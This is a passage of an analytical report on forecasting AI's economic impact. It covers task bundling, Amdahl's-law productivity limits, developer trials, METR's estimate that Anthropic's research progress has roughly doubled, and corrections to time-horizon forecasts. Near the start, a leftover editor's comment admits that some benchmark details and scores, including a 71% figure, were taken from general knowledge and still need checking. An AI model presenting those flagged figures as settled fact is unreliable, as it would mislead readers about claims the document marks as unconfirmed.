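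A forecaster should therefore choose the benchmark that most resembles the job. *GDPval* is the better guide to drafting documents from a complete set of materials, and the Remote Labor Index is the better guide to delivering a finished multimedia project. Neither tests work in which the instructions change halfway through. The Remote Labor Index left out projects that required discussion with the client, so its scores don't measure how agents would handle a client who keeps changing the brief, or how much they would gain from comments on a first draft.

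<!-- Note to editor: this section's pages held nothing on the Remote Labor Index or GDPval. Their design details and scores (including GPT-5.2's 71%) come from general knowledge and need checking, and 2026 scores are missing. Google's methods for its success chart and Naam's Appendix 2 were also not in the pages. -->

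## From completed tasks to jobs and output

Even an accurate success rate on real tasks isn't enough to predict how much output will rise or how many jobs will disappear. If an agent can do four-fifths of the work in a job to a usable standard, the employer still needs someone for the other fifth, and that person's time then limits how much gets done. But an agent that rarely finishes a long project alone can make the person running it several times faster.

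### Bundled tasks

Models can write a plausible email faster than any person, yet in 2025 people still wrote most of their own. Epoch AI attributed this partly to tasks at work coming in bundles that are hard to separate. The author listed what a model would have lacked in handling types of email he had received. Answering a message about a possible job required knowing whether he wanted the job and when he was free. Following up on a project required knowing what people had said in an earlier conversation.

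Writing the text is often a small part of such a task. If someone takes ten minutes to reply, and spends seven of them recalling the conversation and deciding what to say, a model that writes instantly saves at most three minutes. If explaining the decision to the model takes two minutes, the model saves at most one.

Epoch AI considered some of these problems easy to fix, for instance by giving the model access to a calendar. Others are much harder. A model has no access to what colleagues said in person unless someone records it, which creates privacy and security problems and requires people to accept being recorded. Epoch AI notes that companies have often had to reorganise their work to automate tasks, for reasons like these.

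Epoch AI calls it absurd to conclude that an AI could run the economy if it could do every one-second task, even though all work could in principle be split into such tasks. Each piece depends on the context of the others, and when the result is bad, it is hard to tell which piece caused it. METR's long tasks also have parts that depend on each other, but one agent does the whole task and has the necessary files. In an office, several people usually hold the information and share the decisions.

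### How the remaining share limits the gain

If AI makes a share a of a worker's time s times as productive, and the rest of the job stays the same, output per worker is multiplied by

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

When AI speeds up only part of a job, the remaining work limits how much output can rise. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose AI makes 80% of a 40-hour week instant. The other eight hours of work still take eight hours, so the worker can do at most five weeks' work in one.

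| Share of time affected | Three times as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 times the output | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 2.9 | 9.2 | 100 |

Checking the agent's work adds to the time the worker still spends. If the tasks that took 80% of the worker's time become instant, but checking them takes a quarter of the time they used to take, the worker still spends 40% of the original time: 20% on the remaining tasks and 20% on checking. Output then rises only 2.5-fold.

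The formula uses the share of time, which can be very different from the share of tasks. Suppose a job has 90 tasks of ten minutes each and ten tasks of eight hours each. An agent with a short time horizon that does all the ten-minute tasks has automated 90% of the tasks but only 15 of the 95 hours, so output rises by 19%.

After a fivefold rise in output per worker, the number of workers an employer needs also depends on how much more customers buy. If lower prices lead customers to buy twice as much, 40% of the workforce is enough. If they buy five times as much, the employer still needs all its workers, though their jobs now consist entirely of what used to be a fifth of the work.

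### How output can rise when agents rarely finish alone

On METR's curve, an agent with a four-hour horizon and the usual slope of 0.6 has a 23% chance of completing a 16-hour task. An engineer could instead divide the task into 32 half-hour pieces, each with a predicted 86% chance of success. If specifying and checking each piece takes the engineer five minutes, that adds up to two hours and 40 minutes. The agent would fail on four or five pieces, which the engineer would do by hand in about two and a quarter hours. The 16-hour task would then take the engineer just under five hours, which is 3.2 times as fast, although the agent would probably have failed at it alone.

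This works only if the engineer can separate the pieces and spot the failures quickly. If each piece took 15 minutes to specify and check, the whole task would take over ten hours, and the engineer would be only 1.6 times as fast. So bundling can reduce the benefit of assistance as well as prevent full automation.

### What developers produce with AI

METR tested AI assistance directly in a randomised trial, described in its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025). Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in their own repositories, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet the developers believed afterwards that it had saved them time. METR called the result a snapshot of early 2025. Models have since improved too much for the result to apply to current tools, but it is still a good reason to distrust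 people's impressions of their own speed.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) gives results from a second attempt at the developer trial. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for developers from the original trial and 4% for new recruits, but both intervals included no effect.

METR treated these estimates as tentative because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore probably missed much of the work where AI helps most. It was also hard to measure how long a task took when a developer had several agents running at once. METR thought the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, but couldn't say by how much.

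Researchers can also count what developers produce. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, from 802 developers about doubled. Useful output would have doubled only if the changes were as large and valuable as before and colleagues could review them as fast as they arrived.

Other work from 2026 suggests that much of the extra code doesn't lead to more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases (versions published for users) by only 30%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) adds that downloads didn't rise to match.

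The remaining-share formula offers one possible explanation. Making coding 2.8 times as fast, with nothing else changed, would raise releases by 30% if coding had been about 36% of the work behind them. Testing, reviewing and deciding what to build would make up the rest. But the 2.8 figure uses the 180% increase at the top of the range, and some of the extra code may be worth little, so the data don't establish that split.

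AI companies report larger increases. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR argues that the figure still implies a large gain. If each line of code is as useful as before, every economic model he considered implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output. Some of his METR colleagues disagree.

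Suppose, purely for illustration, that output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of one-third, with other work making up the rest. Eight times as much code then doubles output, since 8^(1/3) = 2. If each new line is worth half as much as an old one, output rises only 1.6-fold. Kwa's conclusion therefore depends heavily on the quality of the code.

Employees' own estimates are even higher. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. This was twice the gain that staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

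Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these informal Slack polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and individual gains don't add up to the same gain for a company. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains why even a fourfold productivity gain would be a strong claim. On one straightforward reading, AI would have to be as useful as letting every technical employee do four hours' work in one, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

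### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Because individual gains are hard to add up, METR also studied how fast a whole company was progressing. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Over 11 weeks, METR staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work.

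The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Unreleased models account for part of the increase. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, although it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or three times.

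METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025. Part of the reasoning, as Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast explains it, is that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but wouldn't explain why it lasted. The acceleration also began at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours.

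Staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, with only early signs of autonomous contributions. Rodriguez reports that one researcher credited promising discoveries to the fact that "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". People supply the ideas and recognise the good ones, while Claude reduces the work of testing each one.

Outsiders can't check most of the case for the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR had submitted a full report of about 100 pages.

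In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That may be a good reason to withhold them, but without them the 80% figure is an informed guess that the public has to take largely on trust.

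The estimate matters for Anthropic's safety commitments, which set a threshold at two years of progress in one year. In August Anthropic said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold.

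### Disputes over the acceleration and its cause

Toby Ord argues that the published scores may exaggerate the acceleration. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which tends to produce a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord gets an acceleration of about 1.4 times. His estimate is compatible with METR's finding about training compute if compute grew at its usual average rate but arrived in one large step. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the scores are only the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. His reply is fair, but outsiders can't assess how much the redacted evidence adds.

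METR also got 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, written before METR's report, raised nearly the opposite concern, that Anthropic may optimise heavily for its internal benchmarks and so inflate its scores. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, used public data to examine the comparison with other companies. According to Rodriguez, Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it.

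Tadepalli does dispute the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and that a company whose researchers become faster has good reason to buy more of it. This R&D compute is separate from the compute that trains the final models, so METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule it out. He uses a model in which

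software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI. If AI doubles effective labour, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast when R&D compute stays the same, but twice as fast when the company also doubles compute. On this accounting, AI labour alone produces 46% of the acceleration. Tadepalli similarly concludes that AI's share at Anthropic is below 50%.

The disagreement is partly about whether to count AI's indirect effects. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was still an indirect cause. But Tadepalli's distinction matters for predicting what would happen if compute became scarce, because AI labour would then speed up research much less.

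For each of these positions, the table shows how many times faster progress is with AI than it would be without it. In METR's figures, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, so progress without AI would have been 1.18 times the old rate, and AI makes it 1.6 times as fast as that.

| Total acceleration | AI's share | Pace without AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 80% | 1.18 times | 1.6 times |
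| 1.9 times | 50% | 1.45 times | 1.3 times |
| 1.4 times | 80% | 1.08 times | 1.3 times |
| 1.4 times | 50% | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |

All these figures describe tasks that are easy to grade. Messier work may not have sped up as much, and METR acknowledges that this could make its estimate too high. The index can also miss real progress. The rise in AI's mathematics scores hasn't sped up much, according to Rodriguez, even though models have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

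### Faster research with low unaided success

Agents working alone have low success rates, which may seem to conflict with METR's findings. At OpenAI, agents completed only 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks without help in October 2026. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research work by August, but people still supervised it.

The two kinds of evidence are consistent because speeding up research by 1.6 times doesn't require replacing many researchers. In the model Tadepalli uses, that speedup takes about 2.4 times as much effective labour if R&D compute is unchanged. By the remaining-share formula, agents could provide that labour by making 65% of researchers' work ten times as fast, while people did the other 35% at their old speed. The engineer described earlier gained even more on a task the agent would usually have failed alone.

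The same model shows why the staff's estimates are hard to accept at face value. If everyone really did 12 times as much work, research would move almost four times as fast even without extra compute, well above METR's best estimate. (Only some employees had the most capable model, and its effects would take time to show in new models, so the comparison is rough.)

Greater autonomy could still speed up research considerably. Suppose agents also learned to do half of the remaining 35% of the work, again ten times as fast as people. Effective labour would rise from 2.4 to 3.9 times its original level, and research speed would rise from 1.6 to 2.1 times its original level. People would still do more than a sixth of the original work, so the company would still need them.

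## From a corrected horizon to a date for transformative AI

To turn a time horizon into a date, a forecaster has to choose a task length that would matter and assume a rate of growth. Suppose the current horizon is h and doubles every D months, and horizons on the work of interest are C times shorter than on the benchmark. After t months the corrected horizon is h × 2^(t/D) / C. Setting this equal to the target length L and solving for t gives

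time to threshold = D × log2(L × C / h)

According to the press accounts that Faisal cites, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and horizons double every 3.6 months. A work-month is 167 hours, or 2.1 doublings above a 40-hour work week. With no correction, the frontier horizon would reach one work-month in April 2027, about seven months after Astra's release in September 2026.

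The 40-hour figure is second-hand, but an older starting point gives the same date. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, had a horizon of roughly 16 hours, the longest METR thought its earlier suite could measure. Reaching a one-month horizon from there requires 3.4 doublings, which would take 12 months, until April 2027.

### What each correction adds

Taking logarithms turns multiplied factors into added months, so each correction adds the same delay regardless of order. The table starts from 40 hours in September 2026 and applies three corrections in turn. Each cell gives the months that step adds and the resulting date.

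| Requirement | Factor | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month of benchmark-style work, 50% success | 1 | 7 (April 2027) | 14 (November 2027) | 25 (September 2028) |
| 80% success | 5 | 8 (December 2027) | 16 (March 2029) | 28 (January 2031) |
| A month of an expert's time | 5 | 8 (September 2028) | 16 (August 2030) | 28 (May 2033) |
| A domain as weak as visual computer use | 50 | 20 (May 2030) | 40 (November 2033) | 68 (January 2039) |

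METR found a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025. A doubling time of twelve months is slower than any overall trend METR has reported, and represents either a marked slowdown or work where AI progresses more slowly than it does in software.

The factor of 5 for 80% success comes from METR's average slope, and the factor of 50 comes from its comparison of domains. The factor for expert time is the least certain because it comes from very short jobs. It may be close to 1 for month-long tasks, which would make the third step unnecessary.

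An error in the starting horizon matters less. If Astra's true horizon were 20 hours, every date in the table would move back by one doubling time.

### Corrections that overlap

Multiplying the factors assumes that they describe separate difficulties, and often they don't. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are tidy, with a 50% horizon of 160 hours, and half are messy, with a 50% horizon of 10 hours. In both groups, the log-odds of success fall by 1 each time task length doubles. Across all tasks, the agent's 50% horizon is 40 hours and its 80% horizon is 7.3 hours, which is 5.5 times shorter.

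Correcting a horizon separately for messiness and reliability counts some of the messiness twice. The curve for all tasks is shallow partly because it mixes tidy and messy ones, so the reliability factor of 5.5 already includes some of the messiness. Dividing 40 hours by 4 for messiness and again by 5.5 for reliability gives 1.8 hours, but the agent's actual 80% horizon on messy tasks is 3.8 hours. In this example, the double counting adds about one unnecessary doubling to the forecast, or four months at the fastest growth rate in the table and 13 months at the slowest.

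The same mistake is easy to make with company data. Astra's benchmark horizon is 16 to 18 times as long as the 50% horizon implied by OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks. That gap already reflects how messy the tasks are and how well the people who estimated the times knew the code. Multiplying it by a further 5 for expert time would count the same difficulty twice and could add 8 to 28 months. A gap measured directly on the work in question is a better correction than multiplying factors from different studies.

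The product can also be too small. On the desktop tasks in OSWorld 2.0, success seems to fall with task length at a slope of about 0.4 rather than 0.6. Raising the success threshold from 50% to 80% then shortens the horizon 11-fold instead of fivefold, which adds another four to 14 months.

### A delay or a slower trend

Doubling the correction factor delays the forecast date by one doubling time. Slower growth delays it more, because every remaining doubling takes longer, and a low starting point leaves many doublings to go. OpenAI's October success rates imply a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 20 minutes on its own tasks, which is 6.2 doublings short of a month.

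| Doubling time on OpenAI's tasks | Time to a one-month horizon | Date | Benchmark horizon by then, if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 22 months | August 2028 | 1.4 working years |
| 5 months | 31 months | May 2029 | 7.5 working years |
| 7 months | 43 months | May 2030 | 80 working years |
| 12 months | 74 months | December 2032 | 30,000 working years |

In the first row, the time horizon on real work grows as fast as the benchmark horizon, so the 17-fold gap delays the threshold by only 15 months. In the last row, the starting gap is the same but the real-work horizon grows more slowly, and the threshold arrives more than four years later than in the first row.

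The final column is a reason to doubt that the two growth rates could stay far apart for long. It is hard to picture an agent that can complete 80-year benchmark tasks but only month-long projects in real research. Before the gap grew that wide, either benchmark growth would slow too or the benchmark's hours would no longer be a useful measure. The late dates remain possible, since both trends could slow together.

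The growth rate matters even more at 80% success. With a separate slope for each month, OpenAI's four published success rates imply an 80% horizon of 16 minutes that doubles every 19 months and would reach one month in almost 15 years. With one shared slope, the same rates imply an 80% horizon of 31 minutes that doubles every 3.6 months and would reach one month in two and a half years. The choice between these two reasonable fits moves the date by 12 years, more than any single correction in the earlier table.

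### What counts as transformative

The target length L depends on what the forecaster wants AI to be able to do. Kwa and colleagues used month-long software tasks, and *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of their work, gives a range of 2027 to 2031. This threshold is the easiest to connect to the benchmark, but it describes what a model can do rather than its effect on jobs.

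The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario of a rapid takeoff in AI capabilities, instead defines thresholds by what a company would choose. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

This test compares having only the AI with having only the engineers, so a company could pass it while its engineers were still useful. In a related survey question in November, OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. An automated coder would be worth as much as all the software engineers, so by this rough comparison OpenAI was some way short of having one.

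| Threshold | Test |
|---|---|
| Month-long software tasks | Succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 167 hours |
| Automated coder | A leading company would give up its software engineers before it gave up AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Dramatic acceleration of AI research | AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one |
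| Top-expert-dominating AI | Better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, enough to automate all white-collar work |

Anthropic set the acceleration threshold for its own safety policy. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company planned to make its models harder to steal and be monitoring its internal AI development by the time it reached the threshold. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that a company can cross this threshold while agents still need a great deal of human help. Automating most remote work is a much higher bar, since it requires AI to do well in the office domains where it is weakest as well as in software.

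Only the first threshold specifies a task length. For an automated coder, someone has to judge what horizon would be enough, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, cut his requirement from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by about six months if horizons double every 3.6 months and by 11 if they double every seven. A working year is 2,000 hours, so by the formula a 40-hour horizon would grow to that length in 20 months at the faster rate, reaching it in May 2028.

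Kokotajlo's colleagues and critics could reasonably require a much shorter horizon. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR points out that human projects become easier to divide as they get longer. Several people can't usefully debug one failing test together, but they can often split a month-long software project into parts such as a checkout page and an inventory panel. If nearly all long projects are collections of shorter ones, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing the others.

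An 80-hour requirement is only one doubling above Astra's reported horizon, or 3.3 doublings if "consistently" means 80% success. Cotra thinks dividing up a project this way probably won't fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. She still expects the approach to work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, because agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more thorough records than human teams.

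The date also depends on how well the task is specified. By March 2026, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra concludes that their horizon on extremely well-specified software tasks was already over 100 hours, when METR's estimate was 12 hours. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* similarly separates software tasks that are easy and cheap to check from other work, and singles out those that need few new ideas. AI may already have crossed the one-month threshold for that narrow category.

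### A forecast that was too low within weeks

In mid-January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile 15 and her 80th percentile 40. The leading model then had a horizon of about five hours, so her median implied a doubling time of about six months, slightly shorter than in the long-run trend.

Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February. Of the suite's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She raised her guess for the time horizon at the end of the year to over 100 hours.

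Astra's 40 hours equals the 80th percentile of her January forecast. The horizon grew from five to 40 hours in a little over nine months, doubling about every three months, so the error lay mainly in the assumed growth rate, not the starting point. Her revised guess may prove somewhat high, because at 3.6 months per doubling, 40 hours in September becomes about 85 by the end of December.

Both guesses were about tasks like METR's, so the miss is evidence that informed people can underestimate the benchmark trend, but not that they underestimate progress on messier work. Others also underestimated the effect of AI on AI research. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's later estimate for Anthropic.

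### How the AI Futures forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions. Its December 2025 model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. Much of the change came from lower expectations of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. A Japanese trade-press article, 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026), gives the new model's central dates as May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence.

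*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the forecasters used METR's horizons to set how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) an automated coder would need, rather than extending the horizons in a straight line. The model then estimated when a company would have that much, as AI itself sped up research. Requiring a horizon of one year instead of three therefore lowers the compute needed and brings the date forward.

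By April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that contributed to the *AI 2027* work, says the authors gradually moved towards its own more conservative position during 2025, then quickly moved back. The August update changed the dates only slightly.

METR's report on Anthropic led to a much larger revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. Lifland's median had been around 2030. The forecasters put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

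They used several methods, which mostly agree:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only runs that match METR's acceleration estimate | February 2027 |
| Linear extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research speedup per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
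| Extrapolation of staff's self-reported productivity gains | mid-2028 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them extend recent trends from one company. Self-reported gains may also be overstated, as Lifland and colleagues acknowledge.

The earliest date has the weakest support. The group reads METR's report as implying that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at under 4%. The forecast keeps only the runs that match this speedup, so it comes from the extreme tail of a model that had just failed. When the group also required runs to show a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later. The group looked for the reason its model had failed but reached no strong conclusion.

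### Transfer through AI research

These forecasts depend on AI becoming good enough at AI research to build successors that can do other kinds of work, so they don't require a long software horizon to carry over directly to accounting or law. As thezvi describes the argument, a company with superhuman AI researchers would use them to improve its AI and quickly arrive at systems that can automate all white-collar work. If that is right, closing the 50-fold gap for visual computer use could take less than 20 months, because research would be much faster.

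The argument depends heavily on research taste, the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments. On current evidence, agents are weakest at this. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, according to its November update. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and thinks understanding their abilities there will take much more work.

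Research taste may still improve quickly, and a company might not need much of it if it can test many mediocre ideas. Computing power would then limit progress. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If they are right, progress would speed up less from here than Lifland and colleagues expect, unless spending keeps accelerating.

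### Longer forecasts

Suppose a forecaster doesn't expect AI to outperform strong professionals in every office occupation until 2050. Even with all three corrections in the first table, a one-month horizon is 12.3 doublings away. If AI didn't reach that horizon until 2050, each doubling would have to take nearly two years. The forecaster must therefore expect the trend to slow sharply, or think that a reliable month-long horizon in a weak domain is still far from outperforming strong professionals everywhere. The second view is reasonable, since the benchmark doesn't measure how much better an agent is than a person.

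Naam, who objects to short timelines, calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario, which had AI doing months-long software tasks by now, overestimates by a factor of more than 100 the length of real research tasks that AI can do. He also concedes that under exponential growth a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is a delay of about two years, so a much later date depends on his claim that AI is improving more slowly at real work.

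A person can share most of the AI Futures Project's assumptions and still expect a later date. thezvi agrees with the direction of the project's November revision and thinks much of it should have come months earlier, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Without a deliberate slowdown, thezvi would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.
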